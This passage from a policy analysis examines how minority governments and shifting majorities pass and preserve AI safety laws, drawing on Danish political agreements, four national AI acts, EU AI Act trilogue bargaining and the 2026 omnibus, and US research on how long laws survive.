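*Government Coalitions and Legislative Success Under Presidentialism and Parliamentarism* (Cheibub, Przeworski and Saiegh, 2004) studied almost all the democracies that existed between 1946 and 1999 and found that minority governments were no less successful at passing legislation than majority coalitions. The result covers presidents as well as prime ministers, so it is relevant to South Korea and Taiwan.

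Success rates can be misleading, though, because a government decides which bills to introduce. Suppose a majority government and a minority government each have 100 ideas for laws. The majority government introduces 90 bills and passes 86. The minority government asks other parties first, introduces only the 62 bills that seem likely to pass, and passes 59. Both have a success rate of about 95%, but the majority government has passed 27 more laws.

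A government that could predict every vote would never lose one, however weak it was. Saiegh's *Lawmaking* argues that a government's success depends mainly on how unpredictable legislators are and what resources it has to buy votes. On this view, governments lose partly because they miscount votes. In the Canadian data, the government voted alone, and therefore lost, on just over 6% of its motions under the Liberals and 10% under the Conservatives. These figures exclude the unknown number of bills that the two cabinets discussed and then dropped.

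One way to correct for this is to measure how many election promises a government keeps, because parties make promises before they know which bills could pass. Thürk and Stecker report that minority and majority governments keep their promises at about the same rate, and that the German state government did as well on this measure as majority coalitions. The measure is imperfect because a party that expects to govern in a minority might promise less, and because easy and hard promises count equally. Still, the result makes it less likely that minority governments look successful only because they avoid proposing bills that would fail.

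The count also doesn't measure what a government gave up to keep each promise. If a minister promised "rules for frontier AI" and then removed audits from the bill to win over a partner, a researcher might well record the promise as kept.

### How Danish parties make a majority last

Bill-by-bill majorities have the same weakness as the vote trades among blocs A, B and C. A government that passes incident reporting with one party this year can weaken it with another party next year. Danish parties guard against this with the *politisk forlig*, a political agreement between the government and some opposition parties on one area of policy. Christiansen, in *Politiske forlig og deres påvirkning af det danske demokrati*, describes how it works:

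1. The minister invites spokespeople from the parties that the government wants to include. They usually negotiate with the minister and not in a parliamentary committee.
2. The parties agree on a policy. If it needs legislation, the government introduces the bills and the parties to the agreement supply the majority.
3. Those parties typically join a follow-up group, and each of them gets a veto over changes while the agreement lasts.
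4. A party can withdraw, but its withdrawal takes effect only after the next general election. Changes agreed without one of the parties must also wait until then.

Suppose the largest party in the earlier example of 40, 35 and 25 seats governs alone. It passes incident reporting with the second party and an evaluation requirement with the third. Without a forlig, the government and the third party could later use their 65 votes to weaken incident reporting. If each law is covered by a forlig, the second party can block changes to incident reporting until the next election, and the third party can do the same for the evaluation requirement. Each party can therefore support its own measure without demanding that both go into one bill.

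No court enforces these agreements. Neither the Danish constitution nor the parliament's rules mention them, yet Christiansen says that parties very rarely break them. Christiansen and Seeberg (2016) explain in *Cooperation between counterparts in parliament from an agenda-setting perspective* that a party that breaks an agreement may have to wait years before the others include it in a new one, and that Danish parties need each other too often to risk that.

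Denmark had 115 agreements in force in February 2021. Christiansen also counts 105 that the parties made between 2019 and 2021, leaving out those on Covid-19. The Social Democratic government took part in all of them, and its partners varied a good deal:

| Party | Agreements joined, out of 105 |
| --- | --- |
| Social Liberals (centre) | 102 |
| Socialist People's Party (left) | 96 |
| Liberals (centre-right, the largest opposition party) | 77 |
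| Red–Green Alliance (far left) | 76 |
| Danish People's Party (nationalist right) | 49 |
| New Right (far right) | 31 |

Of the 105 agreements, 83 included parties from both the left and right blocs, and 15 included every party. Broad agreements tend to last longer, because a narrow one lapses if its parties lose their majority at an election. But Danish parties don't always prefer broad deals. Between 2001 and 2011, when the right-wing government usually had a majority with one support party, up to half of the agreements stayed within one bloc.

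Agreements are mostly for important matters. Christiansen and Seeberg found 325 agreements between 1973 and 2003, covering about 20% of all laws. Many contain several measures. In 2004 a right-wing Danish government that had campaigned against green spending signed an energy agreement with every party except the Red–Green Alliance. It included two offshore wind farms, subsidies for biogas, and 130 million kroner for solar research. Danish governments thus change partners between subjects but often package measures on the same subject together.

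The government also faces less criticism from the opposition on a subject after an agreement. Christiansen and Seeberg measured the share of the opposition's attention that went to each subject in parliamentary questions and radio news. A rise in criticism made an agreement on that subject more likely three or four months later. After the agreement, the subject's share of questions fell by about 0.16 percentage points, whereas it rose by 0.04 points after an ordinary law. The drop is small compared with a level of around 5%, and the statistical evidence for it is fairly weak, but the evidence from radio news is stronger.

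*Successive Minority Governments* (Christiansen and Nielsen, 2022) notes that Danish governments have served full terms in recent decades and passed many substantial reforms. In *Minority governments and party politics* (2001), Green-Pedersen thinks their freedom to make agreements with changing coalitions helped them manage the economy well in the 1990s.

The main objection is that party negotiators settle everything before parliament sees a bill. Outside groups then find it hard to change anything important, and parties that might have criticised the law have agreed to defend it. This could be a serious problem for AI safety, where independent researchers may notice a flaw that the negotiators missed.

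A Danish commission on democracy proposed that every agreement should have an expiry date, as about a fifth already do. Christiansen opposes a general rule because it would make long-term promises less credible and give organised interests a date to gather opposition around. He does think reopening an agreement makes sense in areas that change quickly, and AI seems a clear example. A party that liked an outdated compute threshold could use its veto to keep it in place for years.

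### Four AI laws without a governing majority

Canada, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan have tried to pass a general AI law while the government lacked a majority in at least one chamber. The table shows how many seats the governing parties held in that chamber.

| | Canada | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | AI Basic Act | AI Promotion Act | AI Basic Act |
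| Government's seats | 160 of 338 | 108 of 300 | 215 of 465 | 51 of 113 |
| Joined with | two privacy acts | support for industry and research | nothing outside AI | nothing outside AI |
| Result | died in January 2025 | passed in December 2024 | passed in May 2025 | passed in December 2025 |
| Incident reporting | yes | no, but some developers must monitor incidents | no | no |
| Evaluation requirement | indirect: risk assessment, and audits on a minister's order | indirect: risk assessment for the largest models | no | no |
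| Compute disclosure | no | no | no | no |

Canada's Liberal government put its AI act in Bill C-27, together with a new privacy law and a tribunal to hear privacy cases. Companies would have had to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, and to notify a minister if a system caused material harm or was likely to. The bill left much of the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which critics thought gave the government too much discretion.

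The New Democrats got the Speaker to allow separate votes on the privacy and AI parts at second reading, the vote on a bill's general principle. The House approved both in April 2023. But the parts remained in one bill, which a single committee had to examine. The committee started with the privacy clauses and had not reached those on AI when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, which killed the bill.

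Canada's AI act, part of Bill C-27, died because it ran out of time, even though the Liberals and New Democrats together had enough seats to pass it. The New Democrats had ended their standing agreement with the government four months earlier, which made it harder to get anything through the House. A separate AI bill might have moved faster, or it might have stalled over its own vague definitions. Splitting the bill would at least have stopped a dispute about a privacy tribunal from delaying the AI clauses.

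South Korea combined rival versions of the same law, whereas Canada's bill joined different subjects. Members of South Korea's National Assembly had introduced 19 AI bills, and OECD (2026) reports that the parties agreed to merge them into one. According to Yulchon, a law firm, the science committee approved the merged text unanimously on 26 November 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law a week later, and the Assembly impeached him on 14 December.

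The Assembly passed the act anyway on 26 December, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions, as The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reports. Opposition parties held 192 seats, so at least 68 of the yes votes came from the president's own party. The opposition could have passed the act alone, but including the president's party raised the majority well above the two-thirds needed to override a veto. An observer quoted in IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* thought this all but guaranteed the law's success.

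The Korean act contains more safety duties than the Japanese and Taiwanese ones. Developers of models above a compute threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. They don't have to report each incident by a deadline, and no outside auditor checks their work. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of what the FRONTIER Act would allow.

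The act also gave its supporters a national AI committee, a safety institute, and help for companies with research, data and computing infrastructure. An earlier bill had lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended, according to Bloomingbit's *'AI Basic Law' Passed by National Assembly*, so a failure like Canada's need not be final. The parties used the same method again in December 2025, when they merged nine proposals into an amendment on AI in public services and access for vulnerable groups (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*).

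Japan's governing coalition lost its lower-house majority in October 2024, leaving it 18 votes short. It had a majority in the upper house, so it needed opposition votes in only one chamber. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba passed his 2025 budget with the support of the Japan Innovation Party, which got free high-school tuition in return. The AI Promotion Act needed no comparable concession. The largest opposition party, the Constitutional Democrats, supported it, and the upper house gave final approval on 28 May 2025.

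The Japanese act creates an AI strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a national plan. It calls on companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials can investigate harmful uses and offer guidance, but the act has no fines. So before Ishiba's government had to look for votes, it had already left out most of what a business-friendly party might have opposed.

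Taiwan's act passed in an even more hostile parliament. The Democratic Progressive Party held the presidency, but the opposition controlled the legislature. In the summer of 2025, recall campaigns forced votes on 31 opposition legislators, all of whom kept their seats. The legislature still passed the AI Basic Act on 23 December. The act sets out principles such as safety, privacy and transparency, and requires the digital ministry to develop a way of classifying risks. It leaves developers' binding duties to later laws and regulations.

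None of the four governments tried to pass incident reporting with one partner and evaluations with another. Each law went through as a single bill, so these cases can't show whether a government could pass the three measures with different partners. They do show that parties in bitter conflict can agree on an AI law, and that a government doesn't need a majority to pass one.

It is less clear what kind of AI law minority governments and their partners can agree on. The Japanese and Taiwanese acts require very little of developers, and the Korean act requires only somewhat more. Canada's bill was the only one of the four that included a duty to report incidents, and the only one that failed. Stricter laws may be harder to pass without a majority, but Canada's bill also faced the privacy dispute and a collapsing government. The 260 votes for the Korean act are good evidence of support for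 a national AI plan with light safety duties. If the same bill had required yearly outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, some of those members might have voted no.

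## How does the European Parliament combine changing majorities with package deals?

The European Union put versions of all three measures in one law, the AI Act of 2024, and passed it through a parliament where no coalition has a guaranteed majority. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of an EU law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote, must both approve it. Parliament can form a new majority for each vote, but it usually settles the final text with the Council as a package.

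### Why no fixed majority governs

Members of the European Parliament risk little by voting against a Commission bill, because the Commission normally stays in office if the bill fails, unlike a prime minister who has called a confidence vote. They sit in eight political groups, and the largest holds about a quarter of the 720 seats. The table combines July 2025 seat numbers from Papakostas, Blavoukos and Matsoukas (2026), *Analyse de la dynamique politique au sein du nouveau Parlement européen*, with a running count of recorded votes since the 2024 election from EUmatrix's *Plenary Monitor*.

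| Group | Seats | Share of votes on the winning side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European People's Party, EPP (centre-right) | 188 | 94.0% |
| Socialists and Democrats, S&D (centre-left) | 136 | 85.2% |
| Patriots for Europe (right-wing populist) | 85 | 38.3% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists, ECR (national conservative) | 79 | 51.9% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 75 | 90.6% |
| Greens | 53 | 73.4% |
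| The Left | 46 | 58.5% |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | 27 | 31.4% |

If every member votes, a majority requires 361 votes. The EPP, S&D and Renew together have 399 seats, while the EPP and the three groups to its right have 379. The EPP can win with either set of partners, much like the middle party that governed with 35 of 100 seats in the earlier example. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left have 310 seats, so without the EPP they need votes from the right.

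The Brussels think tank CEPS compares this to a minority government. According to CEPS's *The EU is looking more and more like an EPP-led minority government* (2026), the alliance of the EPP, S&D and Renew still holds in about 85% of votes. EUmatrix breaks the results down by how the EPP, S&D and Patriots for Europe voted:

- The EPP and S&D beat the Patriots in 56.6% of votes.
- All three voted the same way in 23.6%.
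- The EPP and the Patriots beat S&D in 14.7%.
- S&D and the Patriots beat the EPP in 2.8%.

These percentages understate the importance of the right-wing majority because they count every vote equally. One session in the count included 154 recorded votes on a single non-binding housing resolution. The right-wing majority has won less often, but it has weakened EU laws on corporate sustainability and deforestation. On migration, the EPP has voted with ECR and the Patriots more often than with S&D or Renew. Budget votes still depend on the centre.

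The majority can even change within one law. In the same session, Parliament considered extending a law that lets online services scan for child sexual abuse material. ECR, the Greens and The Left backed an amendment, against the EPP, that limited scanning to people a judicial authority had flagged as suspects. It passed by 235 to 203, with 174 abstentions. On an amendment to protect encryption, the EPP and S&D voted together and defeated the Patriots, ECR and the Greens by 325 to 270. The amended law then passed by 458 to 103.

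Some members want more predictable majorities. EUmatrix's *European Parliament* reports that the leaders of the Parliament's German Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have proposed a formal deal between the EPP and S&D to settle trade-offs across several laws in advance. Like the Danish agreements, it would bind parties beyond a single bill. The EPP has resisted a broad version because it would lose the option of working with the right.

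### How the closed negotiations work

After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each settle on a negotiating position. Parliament can vote on amendments at this stage, so different majorities can decide the text of different articles. Small teams from the three institutions then negotiate in private meetings called trilogues. A rapporteur, the member in charge of the bill, leads Parliament's team, and the country holding the Council's six-month presidency represents the governments.

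The negotiating teams work from a four-column table, with three columns for the institutions' versions and a fourth for the compromise. By custom, nothing is final until the teams have settled everything. A negotiator can therefore concede one article in return for another, and withdraw the concession if the other side doesn't concede the other article.

The compromise returns to Parliament as one large amendment that replaces the text. Members normally vote on it first, and if it passes, rival amendments lapse. In June 2026, ECR proposed amendments to an AI bill, but Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that they never came to a vote because a majority backed the compromise. This procedure gives both sides the single final vote that blocs A, B and C needed.

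The Council must also approve the deal. That normally takes 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Any four governments with more than 35% of the population can block it.

### What the negotiators traded in December 2023

Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, and members voted down an EPP attempt to add the police exceptions that the governments wanted.

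The two sides also disagreed about general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Parliament wanted binding duties on their developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead, at first without penalties. French and German developers, notably Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, had lobbied against strict rules. The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the law.

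The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran for about 22 hours before a break. By then the teams had an outline on general-purpose models, and they spent most of 8 December on surveillance. They finished shortly before midnight.

| Issue | Parliament's position | Governments' position | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | complete ban | allowed for listed purposes | ban, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes |
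| Emotion recognition | ban at work, in education, in policing and at borders | no general ban | ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| General-purpose models | binding duties | France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct | binding duties, with stricter ones for the most capable models |
| Exemptions from the Act | military uses | military, defence and national security uses | military, defence and national security uses |
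| Highest fine | €40 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |

Parliament gave up its complete ban and accepted the national security exemption, probably in return for binding duties on developers and several bans that the governments had not wanted. Outsiders can't tell which concession was traded for which gain. The teams had an early outline on general-purpose models, but they may not have settled that issue separately, because either side could still have reopened it on the last day.

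France kept objecting into 2024, but ambassadors from all 27 governments approved the text on 2 February. Parliament passed it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

### Where the three measures ended up

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

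This threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act, so the cluster of 50,000 chips in the earlier calculation would reach it in less than six days. Developers of most general-purpose models must also record how much computing power they used for training and show the record to regulators on request. The public doesn't get these figures, although Parliament's 2023 text would have put them in a public register. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to report the size of a computing cluster.

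The other two measures apply mainly above the threshold:

- **Evaluation requirement:** Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. The Act itself doesn't require an outside auditor, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 calls for outside evaluators in many cases.
- **Incident reporting:** Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, "without undue delay". The code turns this into deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

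These duties took effect in August 2025, though the Commission could only impose fines for breaking them from August 2026.

Compute disclosure had no obvious bloc of supporters in these talks, just as in the American states. It seems to have become law because the compromise divided developers into two tiers, and the Commission needed to know who belonged in the upper one. The tiers also made binding duties easier for France and Germany to accept, because in December 2023 probably only a few models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and American companies had trained them.

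### How often the EU uses packages, and who gains

*Package Deals in EU Legislative Politics* (Kardasheva, 2013) examines every EU law completed between May 1999 and April 2007, a total of 1,465 proposals containing 2,369 issues in 19 policy areas. It defines a package deal as an agreement between Parliament and the Council that links decisions on several issues or proposals. About a quarter of the laws involved one. About 72% of the deals were made under the procedure that gives Parliament and the Council equal power, and the other 28% under a procedure in which Parliament only gives its opinion (Kardasheva, 2013, *The state of EU law-making now resembles a political ‘Harlem shake’*).

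Package deals were more likely when a law was urgent or distributed money. The governments got control over the financial side and a law on time, while Parliament got more influence over some of the EU's most expensive policies. According to *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (Kardasheva 2009), the thesis behind the article, Parliament could win concessions even where it had no veto, by linking issues and delaying its opinion. Where it had equal power with the governments, it gained from their impatience.

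These findings fit the AI Act only partly. The Act regulates companies and hands out little money, so the governments weren't making concessions to gain control of a budget. But they had reason to hurry, because the Parliament elected in 2019 had only a few months left and a new one might have wanted a different law. Kardasheva also warned that package deals tend to fail when the parties make promises one after another, which is a good reason to put police exceptions and obligations for AI models in the same text.

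### What the 2026 omnibus did to the bargain

Once the AI Act had passed, members could try to undo the half of the bargain they disliked. They got an early chance in November 2025, when the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of a "digital omnibus", a set of amendments to several digital laws. The changes to the Act mainly targeted the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, or as safety parts in products. Technical standards for these systems weren't ready, and companies complained about the cost.

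The AI part of the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The table draws on McGinley (2026), *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act*, and The Brussels Times' *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*.

| Part of the AI Act | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | duties start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 |
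| Machine-readable labels on AI-made content | delayed until 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | machinery rules replace the Act's high-risk requirements |
| Banned uses | adds systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| Small and medium-sized companies | some of their exemptions now extend to slightly larger companies |

The omnibus kept the core duties on general-purpose models, including the compute notification, as well as the police exceptions and the highest fines. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* reports that the omnibus also clarified the AI Office's power over systems that a company builds on its own model. However, the delay to the high-risk rules presumably postpones a separate duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems.

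Parliament and the governments had partly switched positions since 2023, with Parliament now seeking looser rules on one main point and the governments resisting. Matheson's *EU legislators reach agreement on AI Digital Omnibus Regulation* explains that Parliament proposed removing AI in products such as toys, cars and medical devices from the Act's direct reach, because other safety laws already covered them. Parliament's own negotiator, Michael McNamara, conceded that this might deregulate more than it simplified, according to the German article *Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert*. Talks collapsed over the exemption in April after 12 hours, according to The Indian Express' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*.

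On 7 May the teams agreed to exempt only machinery. They did not exempt toys or medical devices, and they postponed the wider question, according to Linklaters' *Omnibus agreement how the EU AI Act changes*. Both sides were short of time because the original high-risk duties would have started on 2 August without a deal.

Parliament approved the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* gives the votes by group.

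| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 1 |
| S&D | 114 | 4 | 11 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Greens | 35 | 2 | 9 |
| Patriots for Europe | 20 | 6 | 51 |
| ECR | 13 | 0 | 62 |
| The Left | 8 | 31 | 2 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| No group | 9 | 14 | 5 |

The three centrist groups supplied 338 of the 423 votes in favour, so broadly the same centre that usually passes EU laws passed this one. National differences were larger than the group totals suggest. Only seven of the 73 French members who took part voted yes, and *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) notes that the French liberals and socialists broke with their groups.

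The EPP could also have formed a majority with the three groups to its right, ECR, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations, which all thought the omnibus didn't simplify enough. Together, the four groups had 342 of the 654 members who took part, 14 more than they needed. But if they had insisted on a looser text, they would have had to renegotiate with governments that had just refused a wider exemption, with less than seven weeks before the August deadline. A new majority can change Parliament's negotiating position, but changing the law also requires the Council's agreement.

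So the omnibus kept the central trade of December 2023, in which Parliament accepted exceptions for police in return for binding duties on developers. But it delayed the high-risk rules, which were the reason some members had supported the Act, and legislators could delay them again. Pisonero Hernández reports that the Greens and The Left thought the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act, but both groups welcomed the new ban on sexual deepfakes, which may help explain why most Greens voted yes.

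Critics disagree about how much was lost. According to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, the European consumer organisation BEUC said the omnibus "rolls back key consumer protections", while the industry group DIGITALEUROPE called it a "missed opportunity" for medical device makers. Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly gained time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

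The duties on general-purpose models may have survived because fewer people with influence over the omnibus wanted to remove them. European manufacturers wanted relief from the high-risk rules, whereas the duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations apply mostly to American and Chinese developers. Those duties had also been in force for almost a year. Two years of the AI Act are too few to show how well such bargains last.

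### Do closed deals weaken accountability?

Facial recognition is the clearest example of how closed negotiations can hide members' positions from voters. In June 2023, voters could see which members opposed exceptions for the police. In March 2024, most members voted for a law that contained such exceptions, and the record doesn't show which of them had changed their minds and which accepted the exceptions to get the rest of the law. Neither chamber had voted on the 10²⁵ threshold before the talks. The public saw the full compromise only in January 2024, about six weeks after the deal, when a journalist leaked it.

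Kardasheva raised the related problem that it can be unclear who has a mandate to make a deal and whether the deal represents the chamber. Closed talks may also favour the groups that take part most often. Papakostas and colleagues summarise a 2016 study of votes between 1999 and 2011, which found that centrist groups voted more cohesively on laws settled early in informal talks. The study also concluded that informal talks made Parliament's decisions less transparent.

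Defenders of package deals reply that voting article by article would not have produced a coherent law. This argument is more convincing for agreements between Parliament and the Council than for Parliament itself, which voted on individual amendments to the AI Act in June 2023 and still approved the result by a huge majority. If each article had needed separate approval from both chambers, Parliament could have rejected the police exceptions and the governments in the Council could have rejected the duties on developers, removing two of the law's most important parts.

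Votes in the current Parliament also give the defenders some evidence. EUmatrix describes a resolution on the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The EPP and the groups to its right passed one paragraph on the funding of campaign groups, 313–245, and another on border control, 290–258. S&D, the Greens, The Left, the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations then passed a criticism of Commission secrecy, 291–201, against the EPP and Renew. The whole text failed, 233–250, even though different majorities had approved these parts of it. However, members may have taken less care because the resolution had no legal force.

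This is a good argument for one final vote on a negotiated text, but it doesn't justify keeping the negotiations secret. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that Parliament must in principle release the compromise column of the trilogue table on request, even while talks continue. Negotiators may bargain less freely if every tentative concession becomes public immediately. They could still publish the full table on the day they reach a deal, so that voters can see which side made concessions on facial recognition before Parliament votes.

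## Do laws passed by one-off majorities last?

European legislators began reopening the AI Act less than two years after they passed it. A law passed by a one-off majority may look even more fragile, because the members who voted for it never agreed to defend it together. How fragile it is depends partly on how it might end. Some of the four main ways are much easier in Congress than others.

| How a law fails | What it takes in Congress | Example |
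| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | a new law, which usually needs 60 senators to end debate | Congress ended the national speed limit in 1995 |
| Weakening amendment | also a new law, but a small change fits easily inside a must-pass bill | in 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without health insurance to $0 |
| Expiry | nothing, if the law has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless Congress renews it | the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information lapsed in October 2025 |
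| Neglect | an agency that doesn't write or enforce the rules, or a budget too small for the work | the 2022 duty to report cyberattacks still had no final rule at the start of 2026 |

Courts can also strike down parts of a law. But Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that a programme can grow beyond what its creators planned.

Expiry is a bigger danger for a duty on companies than for a spending programme. The National Taxpayers Union complains in *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs* that federal programmes often keep receiving money after their legal authorisation runs out. But a company can stop filing reports on the day its duty to report ends.

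### When the supporters leave office

Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle described a problem known as coalition drift in a 1989 commentary in the *Virginia Law Review*. Legislators worry that the agency enforcing a law will pursue its own aims, but they also have to worry that their successors will. After an election or two, the majority may not share the aims of the coalition that passed the law, and it can then rewrite the law or press the agency to enforce it less strictly.

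Protecting a law from one of these dangers tends to expose it to the other. An agency with independent leadership and its own income is harder for both a later majority and the law's authors to control. The FRONTIER Act gives most of its rule-making to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would work for whichever president is in office.

The damage from coalition drift depends on the voting rules. Suppose a law passes with 60 votes in a chamber of 100, and 15 of its supporters later lose their seats to opponents. Where a simple majority decides, the opponents can repeal the law 55–45. In the U.S. Senate, the remaining 45 supporters can refuse to end debate, and they could lose four more seats and still block the repeal. So a one-off majority in Congress gets some protection that it wouldn't have in most parliaments. (Danish parties get theirs from the *forlig*, which gives each partner a veto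 until the next election.)

A sunset clause removes this protection. The same 45 senators would then need 15 more votes to keep the law.

Legislators who expect drift should also concede less to pass a law. Suppose incident reporting is worth 1 to its supporters for each year it lasts, and they have to make concessions worth 5 to pass it. If the risk of repeal is 5% a year, they can expect about 20 years of reporting and should accept the deal. At 25% a year, they can expect about four years and should refuse.

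A research project by the political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, described on Grantome, is based partly on the premise that companies won't invest in complying with a law they expect Congress to rescind. This could make repeal more likely, since a company that has spent nothing on compliance has more to gain if the law is repealed.

### What the studies of Congress found

No study has directly compared narrow laws with packages. The closest evidence comes from research on American laws and programmes in general. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) studies how long federal programmes survive. Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) covers repeals, and he explains its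 results in *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (LegBranch, 2010).

| Study | What it follows | What counts as failure | What it finds about the enacting coalition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maltzman and Shipan | significant laws | any amendment, whether it strengthens or weakens the law | laws last less well if a diverse coalition wrote them |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | domestic programmes created from 1971 to 2003 | the end of the programme | programmes are less secure once the party make-up of Congress changes |
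| Ragusa, as described on LegBranch | landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 | formal repeal of at least one provision | laws passed under divided government last longer, but only over long periods |

All three use forms of survival analysis, which doctors also use to estimate how long patients live after a treatment. Researchers follow each law from the day it passes and estimate the risk that it fails in each later period if it has lasted until then.

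Under divided government, different parties control the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress. Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend laws passed under divided government, or by a House and Senate that were far apart politically. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government were eventually safer from repeal. These findings can both be true because parties that need each other's votes may write a messy compromise that needs repairs but that neither party later wants to abolish.

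An amendment is also a poor sign that an AI rule has failed. If Congress added near misses to the list of reportable incidents, someone counting amendments would count that improvement the same as a cut.

Ragusa finds that a law's risk of repeal rises for about ten years after it passes and then declines. Divided government in later years lowers the risk by 25%, and the risk is 20% lower if the party that passed the law still controls at least one chamber. If the two effects multiply, a law with both advantages faces 40% less risk than one with neither. That protection is useful, but repeal is clearly far from certain when a law loses its original majority.

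Programmes are also most vulnerable when they are young. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studies how reforms survive, told the Niskanen Center that Berry and his co-authors found that a programme has a 4–5% chance of dying or changing into something else in each of its first ten years. Over the decade, that adds up to between 34% and 40%.

In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa draws on his later book with Nathaniel Birkhead to explain why most repeals fail. The sponsors of a new law can adjust its contents and trade votes until they have a majority. A repeal restores the old policy, so its sponsors have little to trade. Ragusa and Birkhead sorted 60 years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Repeals were only slightly more likely to succeed when one party controlled the whole government. They succeeded more often when the majority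 was united and had just returned to power after a long absence.

They also argue that a party defends the laws that voters associate with it. Voters may not associate a law passed by a one-off majority with any party. Rival parties then have less reason to attack it, but no party leader will feel obliged to save it. A one-off majority could therefore suit incident reporting, which hardly anyone campaigns against, better than audits, which have determined opponents.

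The most encouraging evidence for narrow majorities comes from referendums. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, a researcher's summary of a study of ballot measures, estimates that half of the policies are still in place after about 50 years. But legislators in some states can't easily repeal what voters have approved, so an ordinary law may be less secure. The study also finds that policies last less long when their subject attracts more interest after the vote, and interest in AI is growing quickly.

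### Do bigger laws last longer?

In their follow-up project, Maltzman and Shipan found that laws last longer when they are less complex and less divisive, according to Grantome. A short law on incident reporting would probably have both traits. But Congress tends to put difficult subjects in long bills, so when a long law doesn't last, the cause may be its subject rather than its length.

Ragusa's measure has a different problem. It counts a law as failing once Congress repeals a single provision, so laws with more provisions are more likely to fail even if each provision is equally safe. Suppose each provision has a 0.1% chance of repeal in a given two-year Congress, independently of the rest. A law with ten provisions then has a 1% chance of losing at least one, while a law with 1,300, his rough guess for the Affordable Care Act of 2010, has a 73% chance.

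The same arithmetic applies to the three AI measures. If each has a 10% chance of repeal, the chance of losing at least one is 27%, whether they pass as a package or as three separate laws. A study that counts laws would still make the package look almost three times as fragile, because it would compare the package's 27% with each separate law's 10%. A fair test would track each measure and compare how long it lasts in a package with how long it lasts as a separate law.

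The Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, shows how Congress can repeal parts of a package one at a time. In August 2010 Ragusa estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal at least one provision if Republicans won only the House. They did, and in April 2011 Congress repealed a rule requiring businesses to file a tax form for any vendor they paid more than $600. The Senate voted 87–12 for the repeal, before the rule had taken effect.

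Scheffler (2024) uses the term "ghosts" of the Act for the provisions that Congress and the courts removed or cut back. He traces some of these losses to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", in which choices that help a law pass also make it easier to undo.

In 2017 the Act lost a central part of its original bargain. Insurers had accepted a duty to cover people who were already ill, and in return the Act penalised people who went without insurance, so that healthy people would buy it too. Congress set the penalty to zero but left the insurers' duty in place. The Act's sponsors had made members vote on both halves together in 2010, but they could not make a later Congress do the same. A federal AI law that combines audits with preemption would face the same risk, because a later Congress could remove either part and keep the other.

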